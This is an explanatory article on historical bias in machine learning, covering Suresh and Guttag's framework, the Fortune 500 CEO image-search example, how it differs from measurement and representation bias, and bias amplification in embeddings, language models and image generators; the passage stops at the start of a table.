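# Historical bias in machine learning: when a model learns accurately from an unequal world

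## What is historical bias in machine learning?

Historical bias occurs when a machine learning model conflicts with the values or aims it should serve because the world recorded in its data is unequal. It can occur even when a team samples its records fairly and measures everything correctly. The standard example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018, about 5% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were women, which raises the question of whether women should appear in about 5% of the search results.

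The question comes from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, by Suresh and Guttag (2019), two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later surveys repeat the example. The 5% is rounded up from 4.8%. Zarya (2018), in *The Share of Female CEOs in the Fortune 500 Dropped by 25%*, counted 24 women among the 500 CEOs that May, down from a record 32 the year before. The share has since more than doubled to just under 11%, with 54 women going into 2026 (Fortune, 2025), but the same question applies.

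In The Atlantic's *Be Careful What You Google* (2015), a journalist typed "CEO" into Google's image search and got mostly white, male faces. The journalist remarked that this "makes sense", since women ran fewer than 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag later asked whether the statistic justified the results as well as explaining them, which is much harder to settle.

### What a model learns from its data

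In machine learning, a program finds patterns in a set of examples and applies them to new cases, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suresh and Guttag explain the parts with an imaginary system for approving loans. The team building it gathers records of past applicants as training data. The facts recorded about each applicant, such as income, occupation and debts, are features. The label is what the model should learn to predict, here whether the applicant repaid the loan. The team also picks an objective, a formula that scores how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until the score stops improving.

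A model learns, roughly, a set of frequencies from its training data. Suppose 1,000 past loan applicants had the same features and 900 of them repaid. Under the usual objectives, the model scores best by giving the next such applicant a 90% chance of repaying. That number doesn't show why the other 100 did not repay, whether because of bad luck, bad judgment or a local employer that fired people of one ethnicity first.

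A base rate is the share of a stated population that has some property. Among Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, the base rate of women was 4.8%. The share among the heads of firms of any size is different. In a perfect sample of 10,000 portraits, where each of those Fortune 500 executives was equally likely to appear, about 480 would show women. A sample ten times as large would have about 4,800, the same share. A model that guesses the sex of an unseen executive could answer "man" every time and be right in about 95% of cases, which makes it a good model by the standard of accuracy.

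### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually divide the harms such systems cause into two kinds, following a distinction that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew in 2017. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity from a person or group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists housing, employment, social services, finance, education and health care as the areas where this happens. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way.

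The harms of image search are mostly representational. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) explains that image systems do not usually decide who gets a job or a loan, but what they show can affect what people believe about a social group and, through those beliefs, the group's standing. One of its examples is a search for "doctor" that returns more men than women.

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reproduces Crawford's own, more detailed list of representational harms, which includes stereotyping, under-representation, the use of derogatory terms, and failures to recognize members of a group accurately. The CEO search could involve the first two, though whether it under-represents women depends on the comparison group. A page of results with 5% women under-represents them compared with the adult population, but not compared with Fortune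 500 CEOs in 2018.

The same system can cause both kinds of harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that too often mistakes female computer scientists for teachers. The system repeats a stereotype, and if a university uses it to find candidates, women also miss out on jobs. The paper proposes a third category, "aspirational harm", for systems that narrow the futures people can imagine for themselves. That seems a fair description of one worry about the CEO search, though the category is far less established than the other two.

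Research has focused mostly on allocative harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviewed published measures for AI ethics and found 198 that bear on allocative harm and 104 that bear on representational harm, with some counted under both. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) calls research on representational harm "a relative backwater". Suresh and Guttag's explanation is that a refused loan is easier to measure and more readily recognized as harm. By their account, historical bias often involves representational harm, so the concept is often used where the tools for measuring harm are weakest.

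### A misalignment with values

In their early text, Suresh and Guttag defined historical bias as a "misalignment" between the world as it is and the values or objectives a model should encode. They called it a "normative concern", meaning a concern about how things ought to be, and held that it exists even with perfect sampling. Representation bias, by contrast, comes from having too few examples of some part of the population, and measurement bias comes from recording a poor stand-in for what one wanted to know. Better data can help with both, but it would not remove historical bias, because it would describe the same unequal world more accurately.

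The definition leaves open, among other things, whose values count, and the engineers, the company, the people who search and the people in the pictures may all want different things. Other definitions have the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues, in a scheme that *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses, separate "statistical bias", a gap between the world and the data, from "societal bias", a gap between the world and the "world as it should and could be". The 2020 paper objects that nobody defines this better world, and that defining it takes a philosophical account of what is just. Under such an account, some differences between groups might even be just, in which case an unequal world could contain no societal bias.

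*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) has the same difficulty. It defines historical bias as occurring when a variable that matters for a task depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex, "but in principle it should not". The paper accepts that whether historical bias is present therefore depends on a prior worldview about how equal the groups really are. Two people can agree on every number about chief executives and still disagree about whether the numbers contain historical bias. If one thinks the 4.8% comes from exclusion and the other thinks it comes from free choices about careers, a larger sample of executives won't settle the disagreement.

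The word "objectives" matters as well as "values" because the same data can be fine for one purpose and troubling for another. Suppose a bank's past loan decisions were prejudiced. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if the aim is to predict what this bank will do next, a good model should reproduce the prejudice, because the prejudice is part of what the bank does. The same model is a problem if the aim is to help loan officers decide. The paper cites Google's image search as a case in which the designers based their norm on how the world should be.

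A purely predictive purpose may not always defend a model against the charge of bias. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues that an algorithm that accurately reproduces an inequality can thereby reinforce it. The paper counts it as gender bias when an image search for an occupation that men dominate returns photographs of men, even if the results are accurate. The defence still seems reasonable for a forecast that stays in a research office, since it has little effect on what it forecasts, but weaker for search results, which reach everyone who searches for the occupation.

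People encode values in a model indirectly, by choosing which examples to collect, which label to predict and which errors the objective should penalize. Training then fixes the result in the model's internal numbers. These choices encode values even when the team makes them without thinking about values. The usual default is to match the data as closely as possible, which amounts to accepting the world's current proportions, such as the share of chief executives who are men, as the target.

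On this definition, historical bias depends on both the dataset and the purpose it is used for. A file of 500 executives, 24 of them women, is an excellent record for an economist who studies boardrooms. Whether it is a good guide for an image search depends on what the search is for.

### From misalignment to harm

The paper went through several revisions, and the definition had changed by the time the paper appeared at a conference in October 2021 as *A Framework of Potential Sources of Harm*. In this version, Suresh and Guttag (2021) write that historical bias can arise even with perfect measurement and sampling. It now occurs when the world, as it is "or was", leads to a model with "harmful outcomes". The definition no longer includes values and objectives or the CEO search.

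An example about word embeddings replaces it. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, which a program learns from large bodies of text such as news articles and Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so occupations become associated with gender. For example, "nurse" ends up close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2018 study by Garg and colleagues, who found that embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflect the biases of that decade. The added "or was" covers cases like this, in which a model accurately reflects a world that no longer exists. A translation program or chatbot built on old text can carry its stereotypes into the present.

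Translation is also an easier example. Many people would defend a search engine that shows chief executives as they are, but far fewer would insist that translation software should preserve its source texts' assumptions about nurses.

The change of test, from misalignment to harm, matters more than the change of example. One can check for misalignment before any model exists by comparing the data with the stated aim. To establish harm, someone has to say who gets hurt and how, and ideally show it. That is fairly direct for a biased loan decision, but for a page of pictures it takes a causal claim about how the pictures affect the people who see them.

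The two definitions can also classify the same model differently. If a publisher wants half the executives in an internal picture library to be women, and an accurate model supplies one in twenty, the model is misaligned with the publisher's values. That is historical bias under the early definition, but quite possibly nobody is worse off, as the 2021 definition requires. The reverse can happen with a lender that cares only about profit and doesn't object to inequality. If "values" means the lender's values, its model has no historical bias under the early definition, however many people it denies loans. Under the 2021 definition it does, because the applicants are worse off whatever the lender values. The strongest argument for the change is that the early definition makes it easier for a model to count as unbiased when its builder has few values.

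A definition based on harm still requires a value judgment. Suresh and Guttag describe representational harm as stigmatizing or stereotyping a group, and someone has to decide when an accurate picture amounts to a stereotype. The early definition made that judgment explicit. It seems best to define historical bias as a conflict with values or aims that exists even when the data are accurate, and to treat harm as the main reason to care about it.

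Suresh and Guttag connect historical bias to the "preexisting bias" that Friedman and Nissenbaum described in 1996, at least where that term covers social stereotypes that show up in datasets. Other authors use "social bias", "life bias" or "structural bias" to mean much the same thing.

### Who should answer the CEO question

In the early text, Suresh and Guttag answer their own question by saying that a range of stakeholders, including the people the results affect, should assess the harms a given result could cause and then make a judgment. They add that this judgment may go against the available data, even if the data reflect the world perfectly. They also mention that Google had recently changed its results for "CEO" to show a larger proportion of women.

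So harm was part of their thinking from the start. It sat in the answer to the example before it moved into the definition.

This answer is sensible but incomplete. It rules out the argument that accurate results leave nothing to discuss, and it specifies who should take part. But it gives no percentage, and no way to proceed when the participants disagree, as they will. Suresh and Guttag's 2021 text illustrates this problem with software that predicts crime. The police may care most about not missing dangerous people, while the communities they patrol may care most about not having innocent people marked as dangerous. Asking both groups reveals the conflict, but somebody still has to choose an error rate.

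The 2021 text drops the CEO example and its answer but keeps a more general form of the principle, that engagement with an application's stakeholders should inform the search for sources of harm. It also allows that sometimes nobody should deploy the system, a possibility the CEO question tends to obscure.

### How the example changed in the retelling

Many readers know the CEO example from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal version 2021), rather than from its source. They credit Suresh and Guttag but describe a different case. They write that a 2018 image search for "women CEOs" returned fewer pictures of female executives because only 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, and that the results were "of course reflecting the reality". The same wording appears in an earlier preprint, so it was not introduced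 in the final edit.

Changing the query from "CEO" to "women CEOs" spoils the example. A search engine that returns men for "women CEOs" has returned irrelevant results, and the share of women in the Fortune 500 doesn't excuse this, since 24 women are enough to fill a page of pictures. The original query doesn't specify gender, so there is a real question about what to show.

The retelling also presents a question as a finding. Suresh and Guttag asked whether search results should match the 5%, a number they took from a magazine article that was about companies and included no search results. Mehrabi and colleagues report that the results did match reality, but cite no measurement of any search. The early text's only statement about actual results was that Google had raised the proportion of women, which suggests that the results did not faithfully reflect the workforce.

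They also change the definition, describing historical bias as "already existing bias" and socio-technical issues in the world that can seep into the data, even with perfect sampling and feature selection. This version omits values and objectives and places the bias entirely in the world. They still say that whether search algorithms should reflect this reality is worth considering, but they no longer mention the stakeholders who were supposed to consider it.

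Later papers differ even more from the source. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) describes a search for "women CEOs" that "showed fewer results". *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a search for female CEOs that leans toward men. It also gives the share of women among Fortune 500 CEOs as "5 only", which a reader could easily take to mean five women when there were 24.

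## How can historical bias be told apart from faulty data?

A model can produce skewed results because its data misrepresent the world or because they accurately reflect an unequal one. The results may look the same, but better data can help only in the first case.

Suresh and Guttag tell the two apart by splitting data collection into steps and asking where the problem enters. Take a laboratory that wants software to predict which applicants would make good technicians. In their notation:

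- X is what the applicants are really like, such as how skilled and careful they are. Y is what the laboratory really wants to know, which is whether they would do the job well.
- s is the sampling function. It picks, out of the whole population, the people whose records the laboratory has.
- r and t are the measurement functions. r turns X into recorded features X′, such as the lines of a résumé. t turns Y into a recorded label Y′, such as a supervisor's rating.
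- f is the function the model learns. Ideally it would lead from X to Y, but training uses only the records, so it leads from X′ to Y′.

Representation bias comes from the sampling step, s, or from choosing the wrong population to sample. Measurement bias comes from the measurement steps, r and t. In an early version of their paper, then titled *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) also placed historical bias in r and t. In the 2021 version, they moved it to the distribution of X and Y across the entire population, before anyone has sampled or measured anything.

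The 2021 version is clearer and removes a contradiction. The early text defines historical bias as something that can arise even when the data are perfectly measured. But if historical bias were a fault in r and t, perfect measurement, where X′ equals X and Y′ equals Y, would eliminate it. Placing historical bias in X and Y themselves makes the formal scheme agree with the definition.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

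As with the portraits of chief executives, a larger random sample only makes the estimate of the 4.8% more precise. A sample of 1,000 will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 by about 0.07. A team can change the share by sampling women more often, but that means choosing a new target share, not correcting an error.

A group's small share of the data can also cause representation bias, which is easy to confuse with historical bias. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, in which perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even a perfectly representative sample contains few pregnant people, so the model will probably make more mistakes about them, and extra records of pregnant patients would help. In the CEO case, a model can learn exactly what female executives look like and still show them in one picture out of twenty, so extra pictures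 would not correct a mistake.

### Heart attacks and job ratings

Suresh and Guttag open their paper with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects it had too few examples of women's heart attacks, so she adds more, and the results for women improve. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, trains a model on résumés and human ratings of candidates. It rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model's results don't change.

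Suppose half the men and half the women would make good technicians, but raters approve 90% of the capable men, 60% of the capable women, and no one else. The records then show approval for 45% of men and 30% of women. In a dataset with 100 women, about 30 have a good rating, and in one with 10,000 women, about 3,000 do. The larger dataset makes the 30% estimate more precise, but it is still below the 50% of women who would make good technicians.

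This is measurement bias, because the gap enters at t, where the raters turn real ability into a score. The raters' prejudice surely has a history, but that doesn't make this historical bias, because the categories sort problems by where they enter the data, not by their ultimate cause. In this example, a correct measure of ability would show no gap, so none of the gap comes from historical bias.

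The answer depends on what Y is. If the co-worker only wanted to predict what the raters would say, their ratings, like the bank's prejudiced loan decisions, would be an accurate label. Any objection to the model would then be about historical bias.

Adding records fixes the heart-attack model only if the labels are right. Suresh and Guttag note that a diagnosis is often used as a stand-in for having a condition, and that some groups are misdiagnosed or left undiagnosed more often. If the hospital's doctors had overlooked heart attacks in women, training on more of the hospital's records would have made the model miss them too.

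Errors that fall more heavily on one group are the main worry, because they can create a gap between groups where none exists. Random error in a numerical label averages out with enough data, but random error in a feature usually weakens the relationship the model finds, however large the dataset. Suresh and Guttag are right about the main worry, but their claim in the early text that purely random measurement noise averages out with enough data is too broad.

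### Arrests and crime

Crime prediction is harder to classify because several problems usually occur together. The software is meant to predict crime, but the available records are of arrests. Where police patrol more, the same amount of crime produces more arrests, so the relationship between crime and arrests differs between neighbourhoods.

Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size, and in one year 100 people commit an offence in the richer one and 150 in the poorer one. Police arrest 20% of the offenders in the richer neighbourhood and 40% in the poorer one, which gives 20 arrests against 60. Recorded crime is therefore three times as high in the poorer neighbourhood. Perfect measurement would reduce that ratio from 3 to 1.5, and the difference is measurement bias.

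The ratio of 1.5 would remain, and that part could be historical bias. Suresh and Guttag point out in the early text that even a perfectly measured feature called "crime" might reflect historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods, and that a system that reflects those facts accurately can still do harm.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) argue in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that perfectly measured data would be free of bias in the statistical sense but not in the normative sense, partly because crime rates also depend on how a society defines crime. If a legislature makes drug possession a crime but leaves unpaid wages to the civil courts, an accurate count of crime will include the first and omit the second. That definition is part of the world being recorded if the aim is to predict lawbreaking. But if the aim is to predict danger to other people,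 crime is a proxy, and even a perfect count of it could contain measurement bias.

Sampling adds a further problem, because a team that wants to predict whether a defendant will offend again before trial needs to know what earlier defendants did after release. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this information exists only for people whom a judge released, so the training data usually leave out everyone a judge detained. A single pretrial dataset can therefore contain representation, measurement and historical bias at once, and removing one may leave the other two.

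### Related distinctions

*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a report on a design workshop, summarizes Friedman and Nissenbaum's three categories of bias. Preexisting bias has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from design problems and the limits of the tools. Emergent bias appears later, when users or circumstances change.

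Preexisting bias is a wider category than historical bias, because it includes the prejudices of designers. One of the workshop's examples, which involved no dataset, is a computer adventure game that let the player be a male thief, a male magician or a male warrior. Eric Brok distinguished bias in how a system treats its users from bias in its content. Brok's example of biased content, a voting machine with a list of candidates skewed by forces outside the design process, is closer to the CEO search. Such a machine can display the list without error. The participants found the distinction ambiguous in places, which is unsurprising because somebody still chooses to display the list.

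Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" to cover faults in both sampling and measurement, judged against the world as it currently is. They use "societal bias" for social structures that would conflict with the decision-maker's goals if a policy encoded them. This is close to historical bias, whose definition also refers to goals.

Under Suresh and Guttag's scheme, old data could count as either historical bias or representation bias. Their definition of historical bias covers the world as it "is or was", but they also count a 30-year-old sample of Boston as a source of representation bias, because the city has changed. A sensible way to separate the two is to ask what fresh data would fix. A model trained on the Fortune 500 of 2018 would put women at 4.8% of chief executives, when the share going into 2026 was just under 11%. Newer data would correct that difference, so it is a fault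 in the data. Any objection to a model showing the updated figure would be about historical bias.

### Two assumptions about what data show

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives a more mathematical account, in which a decision passes through three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities the decision should be based on, such as a college applicant's intelligence or perseverance. The observed space holds what the college can measure, such as test scores and school grades. The decision space holds the outcomes. In each space, the distance between two people represents how different they are for the purpose at hand.

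Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim of fairness rests on an assumption about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that distances between people in the observed space differ from those in the construct space by at most a small amount, such as 0.01, so two applicants with similar scores really are similar. Another, "we're all equal", is that every group has nearly the same distribution of abilities in the construct space.

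Friedler and colleagues also define "structural bias", which is roughly measurement bias that distorts the differences between groups. To quantify it, they divide the change in distances between groups from the construct space to the observed space by the average change within groups. A high ratio means that measurement has distorted the differences between groups more than the differences within them. As a possible example, they cite research finding that the verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students.

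Historical bias doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because it can occur even when "what you see is what you get" is true. Whether somebody runs a Fortune 500 company is a matter of public record, so the construct and the observation are practically the same, and the objection to the 4.8% has to rest on something other than a gap between them.

Friedler and colleagues' assumption that "we're all equal" can be read in two ways. The first is that the groups applying to a college really are equal, so a gap in their scores is a measurement error. The second, which they mention briefly, is that the groups do differ, but the college should treat them as equal because the differences come from things outside the applicants' control, such as a poor local school. In that case the scores may be right, and the complaint is about the schools. Friedler and colleagues use a single assumption for both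 readings because the mathematics is the same, but the two readings lead to opposite conclusions about whether the data is faulty.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* fixes this by adding a "potential space" before the other three, using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. People are born with a potential, which they develop into abilities over their lives, and measurement turns those abilities into records. Two people born equally likely to become good at sales may differ greatly at 25 because of their schools, internships or parents' connections. The paper calls inequality that arises as potential becomes ability "life's bias", separates it from measurement bias, and leaves open whether it is always unjust. For abilities, life's bias is the closest match to historical bias, but the concept is less useful for the CEO search, where the inequality may also come from boards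 that passed over women who were fully able.

### Can the data settle it?

Historical bias usually can't be distinguished from faulty data by examining the data alone. For example, approval rates of 45% for men and 30% for women could result from prejudiced raters judging equally able people, which would be faulty data, or just as easily from fair raters judging people who had unequal training, which would be historical bias.

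Researchers can tell historical bias from faulty data in a simulation because they set each bias themselves, whereas real datasets don't come with known settings. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) generates artificial data this way. It adds historical bias through the equations for the underlying variables, measurement bias through the equations for their proxies, and representation bias by changing a group's share of the sample. Setting the bias parameters to zero gives an unbiased process.

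*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information has to come from outside the data. The method lets a team specify how it thinks the bias arose, for instance that 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan are refused one anyway, and training then takes this into account. The 10% figure must come from knowledge of the field or from a small set of cases with both the biased label and the correct one. If the program has to learn the bias and the classifier together, several answers fit the data equally well, and some may be biased. By default, the method also makes the "we're all equal" assumption that true features and labels don't differ by group.

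A small audit can therefore be more useful than a large dataset. If the laboratory gave 200 past candidates a practical test that didn't reveal their sex, comparing the results with the ratings would provide good evidence about measurement bias. The comparison wouldn't show whether a remaining gap in skill was unjust.

### Is "bias" the right word?

Statisticians have a fair objection to the term "historical bias", which in their view is a confusing name for an accurate result that some people dislike. They define an estimator's bias as its expected value minus the true value, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that statisticians apply the word to estimators, not to data. If a method's estimates of the share of women among Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018 average 4.8%, which was the true share, its bias is zero.

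One reply is that bias is always relative to a standard. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, discuss a proposal by David Danks and Alex John London to use the word neutrally for any "deviation from a standard", whether statistical, moral or legal. On this view, the 4.8% is unbiased relative to the real workforce but heavily biased relative to a target share of one half. The reverse would be true of a search engine that showed 50% women. This seems right as far as it goes, and it explains how one person can correctly call a page of results biased while another correctly calls it unbiased.

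Edenberg and Wood see a problem with the neutral usage. If every deviation from any standard is a bias, no system can be free of it, and a company can dismiss demands for unbiased software as technically naive, even though the people making them are usually talking about prejudice and injustice. Friedman and colleagues had avoided this problem by counting a systematic error as bias only if it comes with an unfair outcome. Another option is to talk directly about justice, but Edenberg and Wood accept that this also leads to disputes, because people disagree about what justice requires.

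Suresh and Guttag say they kept the word "bias" mainly because others already used it. That is a modest reason but probably good enough, provided that anyone who calls a model biased also names the standard they are using. Calling a model "unbiased" without naming a standard is worse, because a vendor can use the word truthfully in the statistical sense while customers take it as a promise of fairness.

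### Does "data bias" hide a value judgment?

A more serious objection is that talk of biased data makes a moral question look technical. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that 32% had no apparent moral concern behind them and often dealt only with performance, while another 16% gave vague reasons or none. Nearly all looked for the source of bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in its datasets. Few examined other decisions, such as how to define the task. The survey argues that anyone who calls a system's behaviour biased is already judging it harmful, so researchers should state what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

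Suresh and Guttag offer a partial answer. They object to the phrase "data is biased" because it treats data as fixed and separate from the process that produced it, and they designed their scheme to replace the phrase with more exact terms. Historical bias is the category that most openly requires a judgment, since by definition it involves no error.

But the objection does apply to their 2021 formalization, which describes historical bias as "inherent problems" with the distribution of X and Y. The proportions in a distribution are a problem only if someone has a reason to object to them. Neither X nor Y represents that reason, so a team could fill in the whole diagram without discussing it.

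Deciding whether data are faulty can also involve value judgments. Mitchell and colleagues note that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Lawmakers made the record less complete on purpose because they decided that an old bankruptcy should not count against people forever. A team that restored the missing entries to improve the data would be overruling that decision.

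### Five questions for one case

Suppose a company wants a model to help it hire salespeople. It has records of 5,000 past employees, 400 of them women, and each record includes a manager's rating. The trained model scores female applicants lower than male applicants. The company could work through the following questions in order.

1. *What should the model predict, and for whom?* The company wants to know how much each new applicant would sell. Managers' opinions matter only as a guide to that, so the ratings are a proxy.
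2. *Who is missing from the records?* There are few women, and no rejected applicants at all. If the model's errors for women shrink as the company adds more of them, that part of the problem is representation bias.
3. *Does the label mean the same thing for each group?* The company can compare men and women who sold the same amount. If managers rated the women lower, the ratings contain measurement bias. Sales figures might be a better label, unless managers also gave men the richer territories.
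4. *What gap would remain with complete records and correct measurements?* Suppose women with equal territories sell 6% less in their first year, because fewer of them have sold before, after decades in which the industry rarely hired women. That gap is real, and cleaning the data won't remove it.
5. *Would repeating the gap conflict with the values or aims the model should serve?* For a forecast of next year's revenue, probably not. For hiring, the model would mark women down for lacking experience that earlier employers refused them. An applicant could reasonably object to that, and the company could reply that it needs the sales now. By this stage they may agree on every figure.

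## Why does a model repeat the inequality in its data, and when does it exaggerate it?

A model repeats the inequality in its data because it is trained to make predictions that match that data. Exaggeration often comes later, when a program turns the model's probabilities into a single answer, picture or story. An accurate model can therefore produce output that is more skewed than its training data.

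### From 50 women in 1,000 pictures to 5%

Suppose a team trains a model on 1,000 images with the caption "CEO", 50 of which show women. Given the caption, the model has to produce a probability, q, that the picture shows a woman. A common objective, and the usual one for language models, is log loss. It charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what was really there. Each woman costs −ln(q) and each man costs −ln(1 − q), so the total is:

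L(q) = −50 ln(q) − 950 ln(1 − q)

When the model gives women a probability q of 50%, the total loss L is 693. The loss falls to 215 at 10% and 199 at 5%, then rises to 240 at 1%, because a model that gives women almost no probability incurs a large loss for each of the 50 women in the data. Setting the slope of L to zero gives 50/q = 950/(1 − q), so the minimum is at exactly 5%. Squared error, another common objective, also has its minimum at 5%.

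The formula does not depend on why there were only 50 women. To get a different number from training, the team would have to change the images or the objective.

### From 5% to none

The program can turn the model's probabilities into a picture in several ways. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, about 50 of every 1,000 new pictures will show women, but none will if it always picks the most likely option.

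A model that has to guess is most accurate when it always picks the most likely answer. In the example of the Fortune 500 executives, answering "woman" at random 5% of the time would lower its accuracy from 95% to 90.5%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, note that a classifier trained purely for accuracy on such unbalanced labels learns to give the majority answer every time.

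Text generators often work somewhere between these two extremes, using a setting called temperature, or T. Temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T, as *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) explains. At T = 1 the odds stay the same. At T = 0.5 they are squared, so odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 361, and a 5% share of women falls to about 0.3%. A share of 40% would fall to 31%, and only an even split would stay the same. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, but they make every kind of unlikely word more common, so the text tends to get worse.

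In real text the effect can be smaller, because temperature acts on each word and not directly on a character's gender. Che and colleagues tested an ordinary left-to-right language model on stories about people in 60 occupations. Always choosing the likeliest word raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. That average probably understates the exaggeration, because a prompt that used to produce a mixture of genders now produces the same story, with the same gender, every time.

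They found much larger effects in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. For a story about a manager, a model called LLaDA gave a female protagonist a probability of 66%, but only 21% of the stories it wrote with its default settings had one.

Part of the problem is that the program draws a word for every blank at each step and keeps only the draws with the highest probabilities, so it often discards a less likely pronoun and draws again. Che and colleagues calculate that this can reduce that pronoun's share from 40% to 22%. Discarding unlikely draws can't explain the manager example, where a woman was the more likely option. But the program also fills in the blanks it can predict most confidently first, and these early words tended to suit a man, which made "he" more likely when the program reached the pronoun.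 Filling more blanks per step made this worse, raising the male share from 55% with one blank per step to 80% with four on prompts where the model's own probabilities were close to even.

### What text records about work

Some of the clearest early measurements of models repeating inequality came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings built from about 840 billion words of web text. Each word had 300 numbers, derived from counts of the other words that appeared within a ten-word window around it. For 50 occupations, the researchers measured how much closer the occupation's word was to words for women than to words for men, and compared this with women's share of the occupation in American employment statistics for 2015.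 The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though the program had learned only from text.

The same embeddings also contained prejudice. Caliskan and colleagues adapted to embeddings the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as flowers and pleasantness. Caliskan's team reproduced every association they tried. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, and typically European American names were closer to pleasant words than typically African American names were.

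In training, the model learns all of these patterns in the same way. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), the same researchers argued that prejudice can be identified only by its harmful consequences, so a purely algorithmic method can't remove it. That seems right, because nothing in the 300 numbers marks the employment pattern as a fact and the pattern in names as a prejudice.

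*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017), which Suresh and Guttag use as their example of historical bias, compared census data with embeddings trained separately on American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. In every decade, the occupations closer to words for women tended to have more women in them. The relationship was also stable, so a particular closeness score corresponded to a workforce of about 12% women throughout. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the occupations' average lean towards words for men shrank as women's share of the jobs grew.

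But embeddings trained on Google News matched stereotypes about occupations more closely than they matched the workforce. Garg and colleagues used ratings from online workers of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embeddings, while women's actual share of each occupation explained 41%. With both in one regression, only the ratings remained statistically significant. This makes sense because news articles reflect what people write about occupations, not who works in them.

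A model's output can be too skewed in two ways. In stereotype exaggeration, an occupation's majority group is even more dominant in the output than in the real workforce. In bias amplification, the output is more skewed than the training data. A model can exaggerate a stereotype without amplifying bias if its training data already exaggerated it.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined both the output and the training data of OLMo 7B, a language model whose training data is public. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were much rarer in the text than in the American workforce. The model's output followed the text but leaned slightly further towards men. Lowering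 the temperature from 1 to 0.7 made little difference. Most of the gap between the output and the workforce was therefore already in the training data.

### Guessing the cook's gender

Zhao and colleagues introduced the standard measure of bias amplification. They trained a model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it, then used it to label new photographs of the same kind. For each activity, they compared the share of women in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions.

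A model can produce a jump of that size by guessing the more common gender whenever it can't tell. Suppose 66 of 100 cooks are women, and the model can tell the cook's gender in half of the pictures. It labels those 50 correctly, as 33 women and 17 men. In the other 50, where perhaps the face is turned away, it guesses "woman" every time because that is more likely to be right. It therefore labels 83 of the 100 cooks as women. This is the same effect as in the CEO example, but limited to the pictures where the model has to guess.

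Across 212 activities, the average shift towards the already more common gender was 5.0 percentage points, rising to 7.2 points for activities where that gender made up at least 70% of the training examples. Fewer than half of the activities showed amplification. In a second dataset, which linked gender to 66 kinds of object, the average shift was 3.6 points.

### When captions and prompts don't match

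Image generators at first seem to amplify bias much more. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the output of the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion with its public training data for 62 occupations. For each occupation, the study measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the training images and in the generated ones. The generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from 50%.

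The example of engineers shows why the model seemed to exaggerate the inequality in its data. About 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption showed women, but only 10% of the generated ones did. However, captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. Among mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated their gender, compared with 30% of the captions for men. Seshadri and colleagues found that women made up 40% of the engineer images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so a model that has learned its data well should produce women 10% of the time.

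They repeated the comparison with captions that were closer and closer to the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
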